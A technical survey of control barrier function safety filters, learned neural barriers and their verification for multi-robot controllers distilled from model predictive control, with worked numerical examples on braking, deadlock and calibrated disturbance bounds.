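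The lasting solution is a barrier function that accounts for braking, such as the earlier h − v²/12. This function is negative at 2 m/s and 0.2 m, so a filter that uses it would have slowed the robot before it reached that state. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) takes this approach for vehicles with limited inputs and keeps them in a smaller set from which they can always brake to safety. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) gives an exact test for a single constraint. The condition is feasible in every direction if and only if its largest possible demand is no greater than the radius of the largest ball around zero that fits inside the set of allowed actions. In the arena, that radius is 6 m/s².

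*SC3BF* (2026) proves a counterpart of recursive feasibility for a filter. It shows that, for a car-like vehicle with bounded inputs and an obstacle of bounded speed, suitable parameters make the filter's program feasible at every safe state. The filter's actions keep the vehicle in safe states, so the program stays feasible.

Filtering is harder for teams, because constraints that are feasible one at a time may conflict, as *Feasibility and Singularity in High-Order Safety-Critical Control for Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) points out. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) let the program violate the barrier condition by a slack variable, so it always has a solution. Some slack remains however heavily they penalize it, because the robots' braking is limited. They prove a bound on the slack and enlarge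 the safety margin to compensate.

### GLAS

Rivière, Hönig and colleagues (2020), in *GLAS*, were by their own account the first to turn a global planner's demonstrations into local controllers with a safety guarantee when states and actions are continuous. The name stands for Global-to-Local Autonomy Synthesis. They run a centralized planner offline, reduce the joint state to what each robot could observe nearby, and train a network to reproduce the planner's actions. In place of a quadratic program, a formula mixes the network's action π with a safe action b:

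u = q·π + (1 − q)·b, with q between 0 and 1.

For velocity control, let g be the gap between a robot and one of its neighbours or obstacles. Each of these contributes a vector that points towards it and has length 1/g, and G is their sum. The safe action is b = −kG for some gain k, so the push away from a neighbour grows without limit as the gap closes. If everything is farther away than a chosen threshold, q is practically 1 and the network is in control. Closer in, the version used in their simulations sets

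q = k‖G‖² / (k‖G‖² + |G·π|).

Suppose a neighbour is 0.1 m ahead, k is 1 m²/s, and the network proposes to drive at it at 2 m/s. The safe action is 10 m/s backwards and q is 100/120, so the mixture is

(5/6)·2 − (1/6)·10 = 0

and the robot stops.

The proof uses a potential that goes to infinity as two objects approach contact. Close to contact, the mixed action never increases the potential, so the objects cannot touch. The theorem assumes that time is continuous, that all robots use the same rule, that each robot fits inside its disc, and that all objects start with at least a chosen gap between them.

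The theorem puts no limit on b. For velocity-controlled robots, the mixture is often moderate even when b is huge, as in the example. Rivière and colleagues prove a similar theorem for acceleration control, where the missing limit matters more. A robot 0.2 m from contact at 2 m/s must brake at 10 m/s² or more at some point to stop in time. This state is still safe under the theorem, because b can be as large as necessary. If the robot can brake at no more than 6 m/s², the guarantee fails in this state for the same reason that the quadratic program failed.

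Rivière and colleagues generated about 200,000 training demonstrations in random 8 m squares with 4, 8 or 16 robots, where obstacles covered 10 or 20% of the grid. Sampling every 0.5 s gave 40 million pairs of observations and actions. They trained the network through the mixing formula, so it learned to work with the safe action.

With 2 to 16 velocity-controlled robots, GLAS solved almost all cases. Its success rate, counting robots that reached their goals without a collision, was about 20% higher than that of ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), a standard method in which each robot computes its own safe velocity. Replacing the network with a rule that drives straight at the goal, while keeping the safety module, lowered the success rate to about ORCA's level. All three controllers guarantee safety in this setting, so the network presumably helped by getting robots out of traps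 between obstacles.

With acceleration control, GLAS beat the drive-straight rule by 15 to 20% for up to 16 robots, but did worse than the rule with 32, twice as many as in training. Rivière and colleagues suspect that with that many robots, they push one another out of traps, which helps the drive-straight rule. The network's error on data held out from training was also higher in scenes crowded with robots than in scenes crowded with obstacles.

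In real flights, up to 12 small quadrotors ran the controller on their own microcontrollers, while motion capture provided their positions. One computation took 5.0 ms with three neighbours, fast enough for 40 actions per second. The drones also swapped places through a narrow corridor.

### Checking a whole plan

A filter based on the barrier condition judges one action at a time. An alternative is to give the student what distillation took away, the rest of the teacher's plan. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, train a network to output all N actions of the MPC's plan. At each step, the controller does the following:

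1. It simulates the proposed plan with the model and checks every constraint, including the terminal one.
2. If the plan passes and costs no more than the stored plan, it replaces the stored plan.
3. The controller applies the first action of the stored plan, removes it, and appends one action of the terminal controller.

This is the shifted-plan argument with a network in place of the solver. The stored plan is always feasible, so the constraints hold however poor the network is. The cost comparison also guarantees that the system converges to its goal. A predictive safety filter would solve an optimization problem here, whereas the check needs only one simulation.

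In one test, a simulated quadcopter with ten states had to stay on one side of a wall. The network's plans were feasible in 72% of test states. When the quadcopter always followed the network, 84.8% of runs were safe. With the check, all runs were safe, and the controller used the stored plan in about 8% of steps. One step took 0.2 ms, about four orders of magnitude less than solving the MPC. On a chemical reactor, the controller used the stored plan in almost half of all steps, nearly always because the network's plan was safe but scored worse on the MPC objective.

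The theorem requires a feasible plan at the start and an exact model. A team that starts at rest has a feasible plan: to stay put. But Hose and colleagues leave model errors to future work, and these errors affect a stored plan more than a barrier condition because they add up over the horizon.

Checking all the pairwise distances in a team takes far less computation than optimizing over them, but the check needs every robot's plan in one place. Robots could broadcast their stored plans and change them one at a time, each checking its new plan against the others' stored ones. A lost message would then be dangerous if a robot changed its plan without its neighbours knowing.

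### A short optimization with barrier constraints

*Safety Meets Speed* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps a small MPC running. Its controller, BAN-MPC, plans 3 steps ahead instead of 30 and imposes the discrete barrier condition at each step. A network trained on the long-horizon MPC estimates the cost of everything after the third step. Learning errors therefore affect the quality of the plan, but not the constraints it has to satisfy.

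Tests on a simulated quadrotor among six spherical obstacles compared BAN-MPC with a student that imitated the MPC's actions directly. Over 10,000 random test points, the student was safe in 97% of cases, but in only 50% at points within 0.5 m of an obstacle. BAN-MPC was safe in all cases. On a small embedded computer, it cut the time per action from 2.2 s to 9.6 ms.

They call the safety guarantee strict, but their appendix proves stability, not recursive feasibility. Feasibility can fail when the barrier is a distance function. Their γ of 0.3 lets h shrink by at most 30% per step. If an acceleration-controlled robot in the arena is 0.38 m from the edge, moving toward it at 2 m/s, and brakes fully, h falls to 0.288, 0.210 and 0.148 m over three steps, which all satisfy the condition. The fourth step would reduce h to 0.100 m, a 32% drop that violates it. The three-step problem therefore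 has a solution now but none at the next control step, even though the robot could physically stop in time. A terminal condition or a barrier that includes the braking distance would fix this.

### Deadlock

A filter can also stop a robot permanently. Suppose a robot's goal is on the other side of a long wall and the student commands a velocity straight toward the goal. The filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the wall, so the robot slides along the wall until it is directly opposite the goal. The velocity then has no sideways part, so the robot stops. If something nudges it to either side, it slides back.

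Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) prove in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that controllers combining a barrier condition with a condition for reaching the goal can have such stable resting points, even for linear systems with one convex obstacle. Robots can also trap each other. In an experiment in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, three small wheeled robots blocked one another until someone moved them by hand.

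A student trained on a planner's detours is less likely to propose driving at the wall, which fits the GLAS results. But if a deterministic student without memory gets stuck in a scene where nothing moves, it proposes the same action at every step and the filter returns the same correction.

Rostomyan and colleagues rule out deadlock by design for robots that cross a shared zone along fixed corridors. A matrix in the controller's cost function sets which robot tends to yield to which, and they derive conditions under which the robots never all stop before one has cleared the zone. Their controller is centralized, though. In *A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier Function*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticize most CBF methods for considering only present safety. They add a prediction to the safety condition and compute an escape velocity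 for robots in deadlock.

### Corrections that lead the student astray

Even when no robot gets stuck, corrections reduce performance. In Rahmadiansah's simulations, the filtered drone's root-mean-square distance from its reference path rose from 0.62 to 0.95 m as the reference speed increased. Corrections can also move a robot with a learned controller to a state absent from the training data. The controller's next proposal is then worse and needs another correction.

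*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) tested a CBF filter on diffusion models that control robot arms. In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the filter kept the arm safe but reduced the average success rate to 4%. The paper's own method, path-consistent safety filtering, reached 72%. It turns the student's next few actions into a smooth trajectory and keeps the arm on that path, allowing it only to slow down or stop. Before each short segment, the method computes everywhere the arm and the obstacle could be while the arm completes the segment and then brakes. If those regions overlap in a way the safety rules forbid, the arm carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check.

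With the same trajectories but no safety stops, the success rate was 70%, so the braking did not lower it. On a real arm that sorted blocks next to a person's hand, the success rate was 80% with path-consistent braking and 43% with the CBF filter. Plots of the motion show that the CBF filter pushed the arm out of the region covered by the demonstrations.

The guarantee assumes known limits on the obstacle's speed and acceleration, on measurement errors and on how closely the arm follows its trajectory. The student also receives no velocity measurements, so that moving slowly does not produce inputs unlike those it was trained on. An acceleration-controlled robot in the arena would be hard to control without velocity measurements.

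In a team, stopping also guarantees a robot's safety only if its neighbours follow the same rule. Römer and colleagues count a stationary arm as safe even if a person touches it, but a moving neighbour can still hit a stationary robot in the arena. Two robots that meet head-on would both stop and stay there unless the student proposed a new path. A CBF filter at least lets them slide past each other when they are slightly offset.

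Another remedy is to train the student with the filter on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that its controllers learn to avoid unnecessary corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained this way can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. An engineer distilling an MPC could run DAgger with the filter on, so that the teacher labels the states the corrections lead to.

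### Certifying the filtered system or the student

The certificate in all of these methods applies to the student and the filter together. It would be equally valid for a network with random weights, so it contains no information about the student. Cao and Borrelli (2026) note in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* that a controller trained behind a filter does not inherit the guarantee, so the filter must stay in place after training. They instead alternate imitation steps with steps that pull the network's actions towards safe ones, and then run the network without a filter. In simulated racing, this reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 15% to 1% at the same lap time, although the network is still not certified.

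Keeping a centralized filter at run time defeats the purpose of a local student, because the filter needs every robot's state. With velocity control, each barrier condition can be split between the two robots involved, and each robot can filter its own action against its half. The student and its small quadratic program then form a local controller with a certificate, provided that all robots follow the rule and can sense far enough. With acceleration control, a robot's constraints can still conflict.

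A filter can also provide evidence about the student. If it changes no action during a run, the run would have gone the same way without it. By the earlier rule for zero failures, 3,000 independent runs without a correction would show, with 95% confidence, that the student alone violates the barrier condition in fewer than 0.1% of runs. This certifies the student only probabilistically and only for scenes like those tested, but no robot has to risk a collision to collect the evidence.

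## Barrier functions learned from data and what their verification covers

A run-time filter needs a valid CBF. For velocity-controlled discs, the distance minus a margin is enough, and a single braking robot needs only one more term. But Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) note in *GCBF+* that there is no systematic way to write a CBF by hand for a team with actuator limits. Sum-of-squares programming can search for a polynomial CBF, h, and prove it valid, but it does not scale beyond a few dimensions, according to *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025). Engineers therefore train a neural network to serve as h.

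Any certificate based on such a network involves two claims. The first, validity, is that every state in the safe set has an allowed action that satisfies the barrier condition. The second, obedience, is that the student takes such an action.

### Three penalties

Most methods train h by minimizing the sum of three penalties over sampled states:

- max(0, c − h) at states labelled safe;
- max(0, c + h) at states labelled unsafe;
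- max(0, c − ḣ − αh) at states where the barrier condition has to hold.

The constant c is a small positive margin. If the loss reaches zero, all three requirements hold by at least c at every sampled state. If ḣ is computed with the teacher's action, a zero loss shows only that some action satisfies the condition on ḣ at those states. Using the student's own action instead also shows that the student satisfies the condition there.

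Labelling states is hard because a robot that has not collided may already be too close to a wall to brake in time. If the engineer labels that state safe, no valid h can fit the labels. Zhang, So and colleagues therefore simulate the current student for 32 steps, about a second, from each state. They label the state safe if no collision occurs in that time, label it unsafe if the robot is already in collision, and leave it unlabelled otherwise. When they simulated only four steps, acceleration-controlled robots collided more often.

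### A barrier fitted to the teacher's runs

A provably safe MPC can violate a barrier condition that an engineer chose by hand. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) avoids this mismatch by fitting the barrier function h to the expert's recorded states and actions, but it assumes a known model of the dynamics. Of the methods here, this one comes closest to deriving a safety certificate from a teacher's trajectories.

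The covered region consists of all states within a distance δ of a recorded one, and it must contain no collisions. Take any state x in it, let x* be the nearest recorded state and u* the action the teacher took there. Define

q(x) = ḣ(x, u*) + αh(x).

Training makes q at least c at x*. If q changes by at most L_q times the change in the state, then

q(x) ≥ c − L_q·δ,

which is nonnegative as long as δ ≤ c/L_q. The teacher's action at x* thus satisfies the barrier condition at x too, so a finite number of samples proves the condition for the whole region.

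The set h ≥ 0 must also stay inside the covered region, since nothing is known about states beyond it. Robey and colleagues surround the region with a thin shell, sample the shell densely and train h to be negative at the samples. The same Lipschitz argument then shows that h is negative throughout the shell. Because h cannot drop from clearly positive to clearly negative over a short distance, they do not require it to be positive at the outermost recorded states. The certified set is therefore smaller than the region the teacher covered.

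At the edge of the certified set, h is zero and the condition becomes ḣ ≥ 0. The nearest recorded action must not lead outwards, so the data must show the teacher turning back. Robey and colleagues advise having experts demonstrate how to move away from the unsafe set. In their two-dimensional example, the expert circles inside a ring, and further runs start near the ring's inner and outer edges and move towards the middle of the band between them. Undisturbed runs of a good MPC contain few such recoveries, which is a second reason to disturb the teacher or to sample inside its tube.

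They checked every condition of the theorem in that example, using samples about 0.017 apart. However, they used the gradients at the samples as Lipschitz constants, and the function may be steeper between samples. For neural networks, they know of no general way to bound how fast the gradient of h changes, apart from sampling after training.

Robey and colleagues' larger test had two simulated aircraft with six states in total. The expert was an MPC with a hand-derived CBF, which they ran from 400 random starting states. They trained a barrier network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, then used it to steer the aircraft from head-on starting positions. The aircraft avoided each other every time, including with a second barrier learned from people playing a video game. For this test they report only simulations, with no check of the theorem's conditions. The number of samples needed for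 this check grows exponentially with the number of states, as it does for the uniform error bound.

The theorem establishes validity, because the action that satisfies the condition is the teacher's. It can be extended to a velocity-controlled student whose error at the recorded states is at most ε_D and whose output has Lipschitz constant L_NN. If the gradient of h has length at most 1, the student's action lowers q by at most ε_D + L_NN·δ compared with the teacher's recorded action, so the student obeys throughout the region if

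δ ≤ (c − ε_D)/(L_q + L_NN).

Suppose c = 0.1 m/s and L_q = 5 per second. Verifying that the barrier function is valid then requires a recorded state within 2 cm of every state in the region. If the student has ε_D = 0.05 m/s and L_NN = 5 per second, verifying that it satisfies the barrier condition requires a recorded state within 5 mm of every state. For three velocity-controlled robots with six coordinates in total, this finer spacing requires about 4⁶ = 4,096 times as many samples.

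### One barrier for a team of any size

The number of samples grows so quickly because h depends on the joint state. *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (Qin, Zhang et al., 2021) gives each robot its own hᵢ, which depends only on the robot's state and on the neighbours it observes. If every robot starts with hᵢ ≥ 0 and every hᵢ satisfies its barrier condition, no robot ever collides. Because ḣᵢ also depends on how the neighbours move, the paper describes the condition as a contract among the robots.

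They train the barrier and the student together, using the student's own actions in the third penalty. Like the students of Gadipudi and colleagues, both networks accept any number of neighbours. A barrier learned with two drones was negative when the drones were still apart but approaching each other quickly, so it accounted for something like a braking distance.

Qin and colleagues trained with eight drones and then simulated up to 1,024. In a maze, drones were at a safe distance from one another 97.4% of the time on average. This rose to 99.6% with an extra routine that adjusted the student's actions in about 17% of steps to reduce violations of the learned condition. In a team of 1,024 drones, a rate of 97.4% means that about 27 are too close to another at a typical moment, and 99.6% means that four or five are.

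Qin and colleagues attribute the failures to states where the learned conditions do not hold, even though they hold on the training samples. They prove a bound on the probability of such violations, but it applies only to trajectories drawn from the training distribution. To narrow the gap, they repeatedly collect new data with the current student, much like DAgger but without a teacher.

Zhang, Garg and Fan (2023), in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*, represent the team as a graph with an edge from each robot to everything within its sensing radius. Their theorem certifies a team of a fixed size. *GCBF+* extends the theorem to teams of any size with a single function h that all robots share.

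When a robot enters or leaves sensing range, the input to h changes abruptly, and a sudden drop in h would break the proof. A graph CBF must therefore meet two extra requirements at the sensing radius R: a neighbour at that distance must not affect the value of h, and neither must a small change in its position. Then h changes smoothly over time even as neighbours appear and disappear. The usual argument that h stays nonnegative then applies to each robot separately and does not depend on the number of robots.

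The theorem assumes that the barrier condition holds in every possible arrangement of the team. In the tests of *GCBF+*, robots have a radius of 0.05 and sense up to a distance of 0.5, so more than 80 neighbours can fit within range without touching. For acceleration-controlled robots, describing such a neighbourhood takes over 300 coordinates. The condition also depends on the neighbours' actions, which in turn depend on robots up to twice the sensing range away. A condition that holds with eight robots may fail in a denser neighbourhood, so checking a small team does not show that a large one is safe.

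*GCBF+* distills its student from a centralized controller. At each training step, a quadratic program uses the current barrier function h to correct a simple goal-seeking controller for the whole team, and the student learns to reproduce its own robot's share of the correction from local observations. Zhang, So and colleagues trained it with eight robots and eight obstacles. With 1,024 acceleration-controlled robots and 128 obstacles, more than 98% of the robots reached their goals without a collision. Up to about 20 robots therefore failed, including any that got stuck without colliding. Across their environments with more than 1,000 robots, over 80% of the robots avoided every collision, so as many as 200 may have collided.

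In 32 real trials, six small drones exchanged positions without colliding. If the trials were independent, the failure rate is below about 9% with 95% confidence.

Training does not ensure that the network meets the theorem's conditions. The loss checks the barrier condition only at sampled states and estimates ḣ from the change over one time step. The weights that determine each neighbour's influence were close to zero at the sensing radius, but their formula can never give exactly zero. Zhang, So and colleagues write that it is "difficult, if not impossible" to verify formally that their networks always keep the system safe.

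### Lower values where the data end

A learned barrier is least reliable in unfamiliar states, where it may be positive without support from the data. Tabbara and Sibai add a penalty that makes such mistakes less likely. From each safe state in a fixed dataset, they sample random actions, predict the next states with a learned model and lower the highest values of h among them. The other penalties keep h high at recorded states, so h falls mainly where there are no data. In-distribution barriers have a similar purpose but label unfamiliar states as unsafe outright.

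They tested the barriers as run-time filters for a single robot that had to avoid a round obstacle. With exact positions, an imitation-trained student collided in 21.8% of runs, and a learned barrier removed all of these collisions with or without the new penalty. With camera images, the penalty mattered more:

| Filter on the imitation-trained student | Runs with a collision | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
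| None | 36% | 98% |
| Ordinary learned barrier | 6% | 68% |
| Conservative barrier | 0% | 86% |
| In-distribution barrier | 14% | 96% |

Each result covers 50 runs, so even zero collisions are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6%. When the conservative barrier filtered a simple goal-seeking controller instead, 4% of runs had a collision.

Tabbara and Sibai do not claim a formal guarantee. Lowering h shrinks the set h ≥ 0 but doesn't make it invariant, because a robot at the new edge still needs an allowed action that keeps it inside. The filter enforces h on the student, but whether h is valid must be tested empirically. For a team in a scene much more crowded than the training scenes, a pessimistic h might also be negative in every reachable state, and the filter would then try to correct robots that are in no danger.

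### Searching for a violation

A verification program that searches a whole region, rather than samples from it, either finds a violation of the barrier condition or proves that the region contains none. The standard method is branch and bound, which tools such as αβ-CROWN and Marabou use. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes it as the state of the art.

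Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The program first simplifies each unit, which it can do by bounding the unit's output with linear constraints, as *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains. Suppose a unit's input lies between −1 and 2. A straight line from an output of 0 at −1 to an output of 2 at 2 is never below the true output, but at an input of 0 it allows an output of 0.67 when the true output is 0.

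These errors accumulate through the layers. If the resulting bound still rules out a violation, the proof is complete. Otherwise the program checks whether the suspected violation is real. If it isn't, the program picks a unit and splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is positive and one where it is negative. The unit is exactly linear in each case, so its error disappears. A network with 128 units can require up to 2¹²⁸ cases, though in a small region most units' inputs never change sign, so those units need no split.

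The barrier condition is harder to check than a bound on the network's output because it involves the gradient of h. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each linear piece and jumps between pieces. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such a barrier to be correct, along with an algorithm that can prove or refute it. A condition that was only sufficient could reject a correct barrier.

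Networks with smooth units, such as tanh, avoid the jumps. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) computes linear bounds for tanh networks and subdivides the state space where the bounds are too loose. This method handles significantly larger networks than an older approach based on logical solvers. The paper also reports the share of the state space in which the conditions hold. A share of 99% would not be a certificate, because a robot could leave the safe set through the remaining 1%.

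To prove validity, the program has to show that a suitable action exists at every state. If ḣ is linear in the action and each component of the action has its own limits, the best action sets each component to one of its limits, so the program doesn't need to search over actions. To prove obedience, the program uses the student's output as the action in ḣ. This result is stronger because obedience implies validity, but the program has to analyse two networks at once.

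Either proof takes a lot of computation when it covers the joint state of a team. Three acceleration-controlled robots have 12 coordinates, and cutting the range of each in half once gives 4,096 boxes. Twenty robots have 80 coordinates, and the same cut gives about 1.2 × 10²⁴ boxes.

### Checking one robot at a time

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, avoid the joint state by splitting the proof into one query per robot. Each robot has a barrier hᵢ that depends on itself and a limited number of neighbours, and it must satisfy

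ḣᵢ ≥ −αhᵢ + the sum over neighbours j of μᵢⱼhⱼ, with every μᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

As long as all the barriers are nonnegative, the neighbours' terms are nonnegative too. A robot that reaches hᵢ = 0 therefore has ḣᵢ ≥ 0, so no robot can be the first to leave the safe set. Inside that set, the neighbours' terms can make the condition stricter than the ordinary barrier condition, but not looser. A second network for each robot certifies in a similar way that the team reaches its goals.

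The student may start as an imitation of a model-based controller. Zhou and colleagues then train it together with the certificates and use the verifier Marabou to search for violations. If Marabou finds one, they add that state and 20 slightly altered copies to the training data, and repeat the cycle until it finds none. The query includes the student's own action, so a completed proof shows that the student satisfies the certificates' conditions as well as that the certificates are valid. A distilled student needs this kind of certificate, although the proof only covers the model and the region used in the query.

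The search uses discrete time steps and a learned model of the robots, so the condition has to hold with an allowance for both. For a time step T the allowance is

½T·(L_h·L_x + L_ḣ)·M + L_h·ê,

where M is the greatest speed at which the state changes, ê is the model's error, and L_h, L_x and L_ḣ are the Lipschitz constants of h, of the robot's motion and of ḣ. Suppose T = 0.05 s, M = 2 m/s, L_h = 1, ê = 0.05 m/s, and the other two constants are 5 per second. The allowance is then 0.55 m/s. With α = 3 per second, a robot standing still would fail the condition whenever h is below 0.18 m, even without the neighbours' terms. The model's error is also the largest one found on a grid, which does not limit the error between grid points.

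The query that Zhou and colleagues formulate also has requirements that no continuous function can meet. The function h must be at least some positive constant everywhere outside the unsafe set and negative everywhere inside it. A check therefore has to leave a strip between the two regions unconstrained.

For a line of vehicles with two states each, they report that training and verification together took 37 minutes with three following vehicles and two hours with six. The procedure did not finish with 30 or 300 vehicles, so they reused the networks verified for three vehicles in the longer lines, which added no training or verification time.

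Their theorem does not quite justify this step. It allows reuse if each vehicle in the new system corresponds to a different vehicle in the verified one with the same dynamics and neighbours, but 300 vehicles cannot each correspond to a different one of three. For collision avoidance, it would probably be enough for many vehicles to correspond to the same verified one, because the proof treats each vehicle's inequality separately. This argument does not extend to reaching the goals, because that proof depends on a matrix that describes the whole team.

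For velocity-controlled robots in the arena, the hand-written distance function is already a valid barrier function, so the engineer only has to prove that the student controller satisfies the barrier condition. Each robot can check its own half of that condition, so the search can run over what one robot observes. Away from walls and obstacles, a robot with three neighbours in range observes 14 numbers, which are its goal and the neighbours' relative positions and last velocities. With 19 neighbours, it observes 78, almost as many as in the joint state of twenty acceleration-controlled robots. A proof may therefore be feasible for sparse scenes, with a rule that robots slow down or switch to a filter when more neighbours come into range than the proof covers.

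## When the robots or their surroundings change after training

Wind, a payload or a worn motor makes the model wrong, which also makes ḣ wrong, and the student's certificate depends on ḣ. A sensor error makes the measured h wrong and also gives the student the wrong input. A new obstacle adds a function h that nobody checked the student against.

### Reserving speed for the disturbance

Suppose the state really changes at the rate the model predicts plus an error w, which is at most W in size, and let G be an upper bound on the length of the gradient of h. The error can lower ḣ by at most G·W. An action therefore keeps the real robots safe if it satisfies

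ḣ + αh ≥ G·W,

where ḣ comes from the model. The real ḣ then satisfies the ordinary barrier condition, and the usual proof of invariance applies.

For example, a velocity-controlled robot might face a wall in wind that can push it at up to 0.3 m/s. Here G = 1 and α = 3 per second. At h = 0.2 m, the robot may command an approach speed of only 0.3 m/s, instead of the 0.6 m/s allowed without the margin for wind. At h = 0.1 m it must command a stop, and any closer it must command a retreat. Even if the wind blows towards the wall at full strength, the robot never leaves the safe set. In still air, the same limits keep it at least 10 cm from the edge of the set, even if its goal is closer.

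For two robots, the bound adds both robots' drift, so the reserve doubles to 0.6 m/s. This is too cautious for a steady wind that carries both in the same direction, since that wind doesn't change the distance between them.

If the disturbance exceeds its bound by up to E, the real robots satisfy only ḣ + αh ≥ −G·E. The shifted function h + G·E/α then satisfies the ordinary condition, so the slightly larger set

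h ≥ −G·E/α

is invariant, provided the controller keeps satisfying the robust condition in the added strip. This property is known as input-to-state safety. In the example, a gust of 0.5 m/s exceeds the bound by 0.2 m/s and can push the robot 6.7 cm past the edge. The arena's margin for obstacles is 7.5 cm, so the robot would not touch one. A gust of 0.6 m/s could push it 10 cm past the edge and into the obstacle.

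The student's own CBF residual reduces the same margin. If a student meets the ordinary condition with a residual of at most ν̄, and the disturbance is at most W, the bound becomes h ≥ −(ν̄ + G·W)/α. Near an obstacle, ν̄ + G·W may not exceed 0.225 m/s, so a student with a residual of up to 0.1 m/s leaves 0.125 m/s for the wind.

A payload is harder to allow for because its effect depends on the action. If an acceleration-controlled robot becomes 20% heavier, full braking slows it at 5 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², and its stopping distance from 2 m/s grows from 0.33 to 0.40 m. The robot cannot make up the difference by braking harder, so the barrier function itself has to be based on the lower deceleration.

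Sensor errors also require a reserve. If the measured distance to a wall can be 5 cm too large, the robot's maximum approach speed must be reduced by α·0.05 = 0.15 m/s. For a student without a filter, the proof that it satisfies the condition in every state must include this reserve, because otherwise it shows only that the student's action satisfies the condition for the measured state.

### Calibrating the bound

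The robust condition depends on an accurate bound W, which engineers rarely know. Conformal prediction estimates such a bound from recorded runs. It takes the largest difference between the real and predicted motion in each run and sorts these values. With 199 runs, the largest difference in a new run has at least a 90% probability of being no greater than the 180th smallest value, because the new run is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. This holds for any distribution of errors but requires the old and new runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Runs meet this requirement if they start from independent draws of the same distribution and use the same controller under the same conditions.

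Putting the calibrated bound into the robust condition changes the controller, and the new controller may visit states where the model is less accurate. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this change makes every run unsafe. A robot on a line starts between x = 0 and x = 1 and must keep x ≥ 0. The model says that the robot's velocity equals the action u, but the real velocity is −(1 + x)u. The controller used for calibration always commands −0.3, which moves the robot away from x = 0 because the real controls are reversed. All of its two-second runs are safe, and they give a 90% bound of 1.34 on the model error.

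A CBF filter with this bound and a gain of 0.5 commands at least 0.84 in the direction that is safe according to the model. Because the model has the controls reversed, the real robot drives the other way and leaves the safe set within 1.2 s, wherever it starts. The model error is at least 1.68 from the start, which is above the calibrated bound. This is an extreme case, but it shows that an error bound calibrated on data from one controller is not guaranteed to hold for another.

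### Updating the controller in small steps

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve this by limiting how much the controller may change between calibrations. In each round, they run the current controller, compute the calibrated bound q, and choose a new reserve with

W_new ≥ q + B·(largest difference between the new and the old controller's actions).

The second term covers the shift that the update causes. When the two controllers take different actions, their runs diverge, and the gap compounds over time. If the robot's motion, the model and the controllers are all Lipschitz continuous, the model error changes by at most B times the difference in actions, but B grows exponentially with the length of the run.

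The new controller depends on the new reserve, W_new, so W_new appears on both sides of the inequality. Let K be the most the model error can change per unit change in the reserve. If K is below 1, a simple formula gives the smallest W_new that satisfies the inequality. For example, with K = 0.3 and an old reserve of 2, a calibrated bound of 2.2 gives a new reserve of 2.29, and a calibrated bound of 1.8 gives 1.85.

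The guarantee is that, with a chosen confidence over the random draw of calibration data, at least a chosen share of the new controller's runs stay in the safe set for their whole length. Getting 95% confidence in a 90% share from 200 calibration runs requires using the 198th smallest error instead of roughly the 180th.

They tested the method in simulation on a velocity-controlled robot in a maze of 17 round obstacles. Near the obstacles, a disturbance turned the robot's velocity away from the commanded direction. Each of the 20 rounds had 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs. These are the results of the last round:

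| How the reserve was chosen | Reserve | Runs within the error bound | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 0 | – | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.25 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated each round, ignoring the shift | 2.34 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated with an allowance for the shift | 2.38 | 99.8% | 100% |

Only the last method reached the target of 90% within the error bound. But all three reserves kept every run safe, so the maze test shows the value of a reserve without showing that the extra allowance improves safety. In a second test, stabilizing a pendulum, calibrating once also worked as well as the full method.

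The value K = 0.3 in the maze is also hard to justify from the theory. The controller steers towards its goal with a gain of 0.6 per second. Over the 12-second runs, this alone multiplies B by exp(7.2) ≈ 1,300, so the formula would give a K far above 1. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow engineers to estimate the sensitivity from data instead, but the guarantee then depends on that estimate.

### Treating the student as an update of the teacher

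An engineer could, in principle, calibrate the model error on the teacher's runs and treat the switch to the student as one more update, because the assumption about the shift covers any two controllers. If the student's action stays within ε of the teacher's, the student's model error exceeds the teacher's by at most B·ε.

But the safety theorem also requires the new controller to satisfy the robust barrier condition in every state. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' controllers do so by construction because each is a CBF filter, but a distilled student may not. The update would carry over what the engineer knows about the wind and the motors, but it would not show that the student's actions are safe.

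The allowance B·ε is also too large to be useful. Suppose a worn motor delivers 10% less speed than commanded, the student is within 0.2 m/s of the teacher, and both have a Lipschitz constant of 5 per second. After one second, B is 9.0 and the allowance is 1.8 m/s, almost the robot's full speed along one axis. The actual error is only a tenth of the commanded speed, or at most 0.28 m/s. The theory also requires Lipschitz continuous controllers, so it excludes a teacher whose action jumps between left and right.

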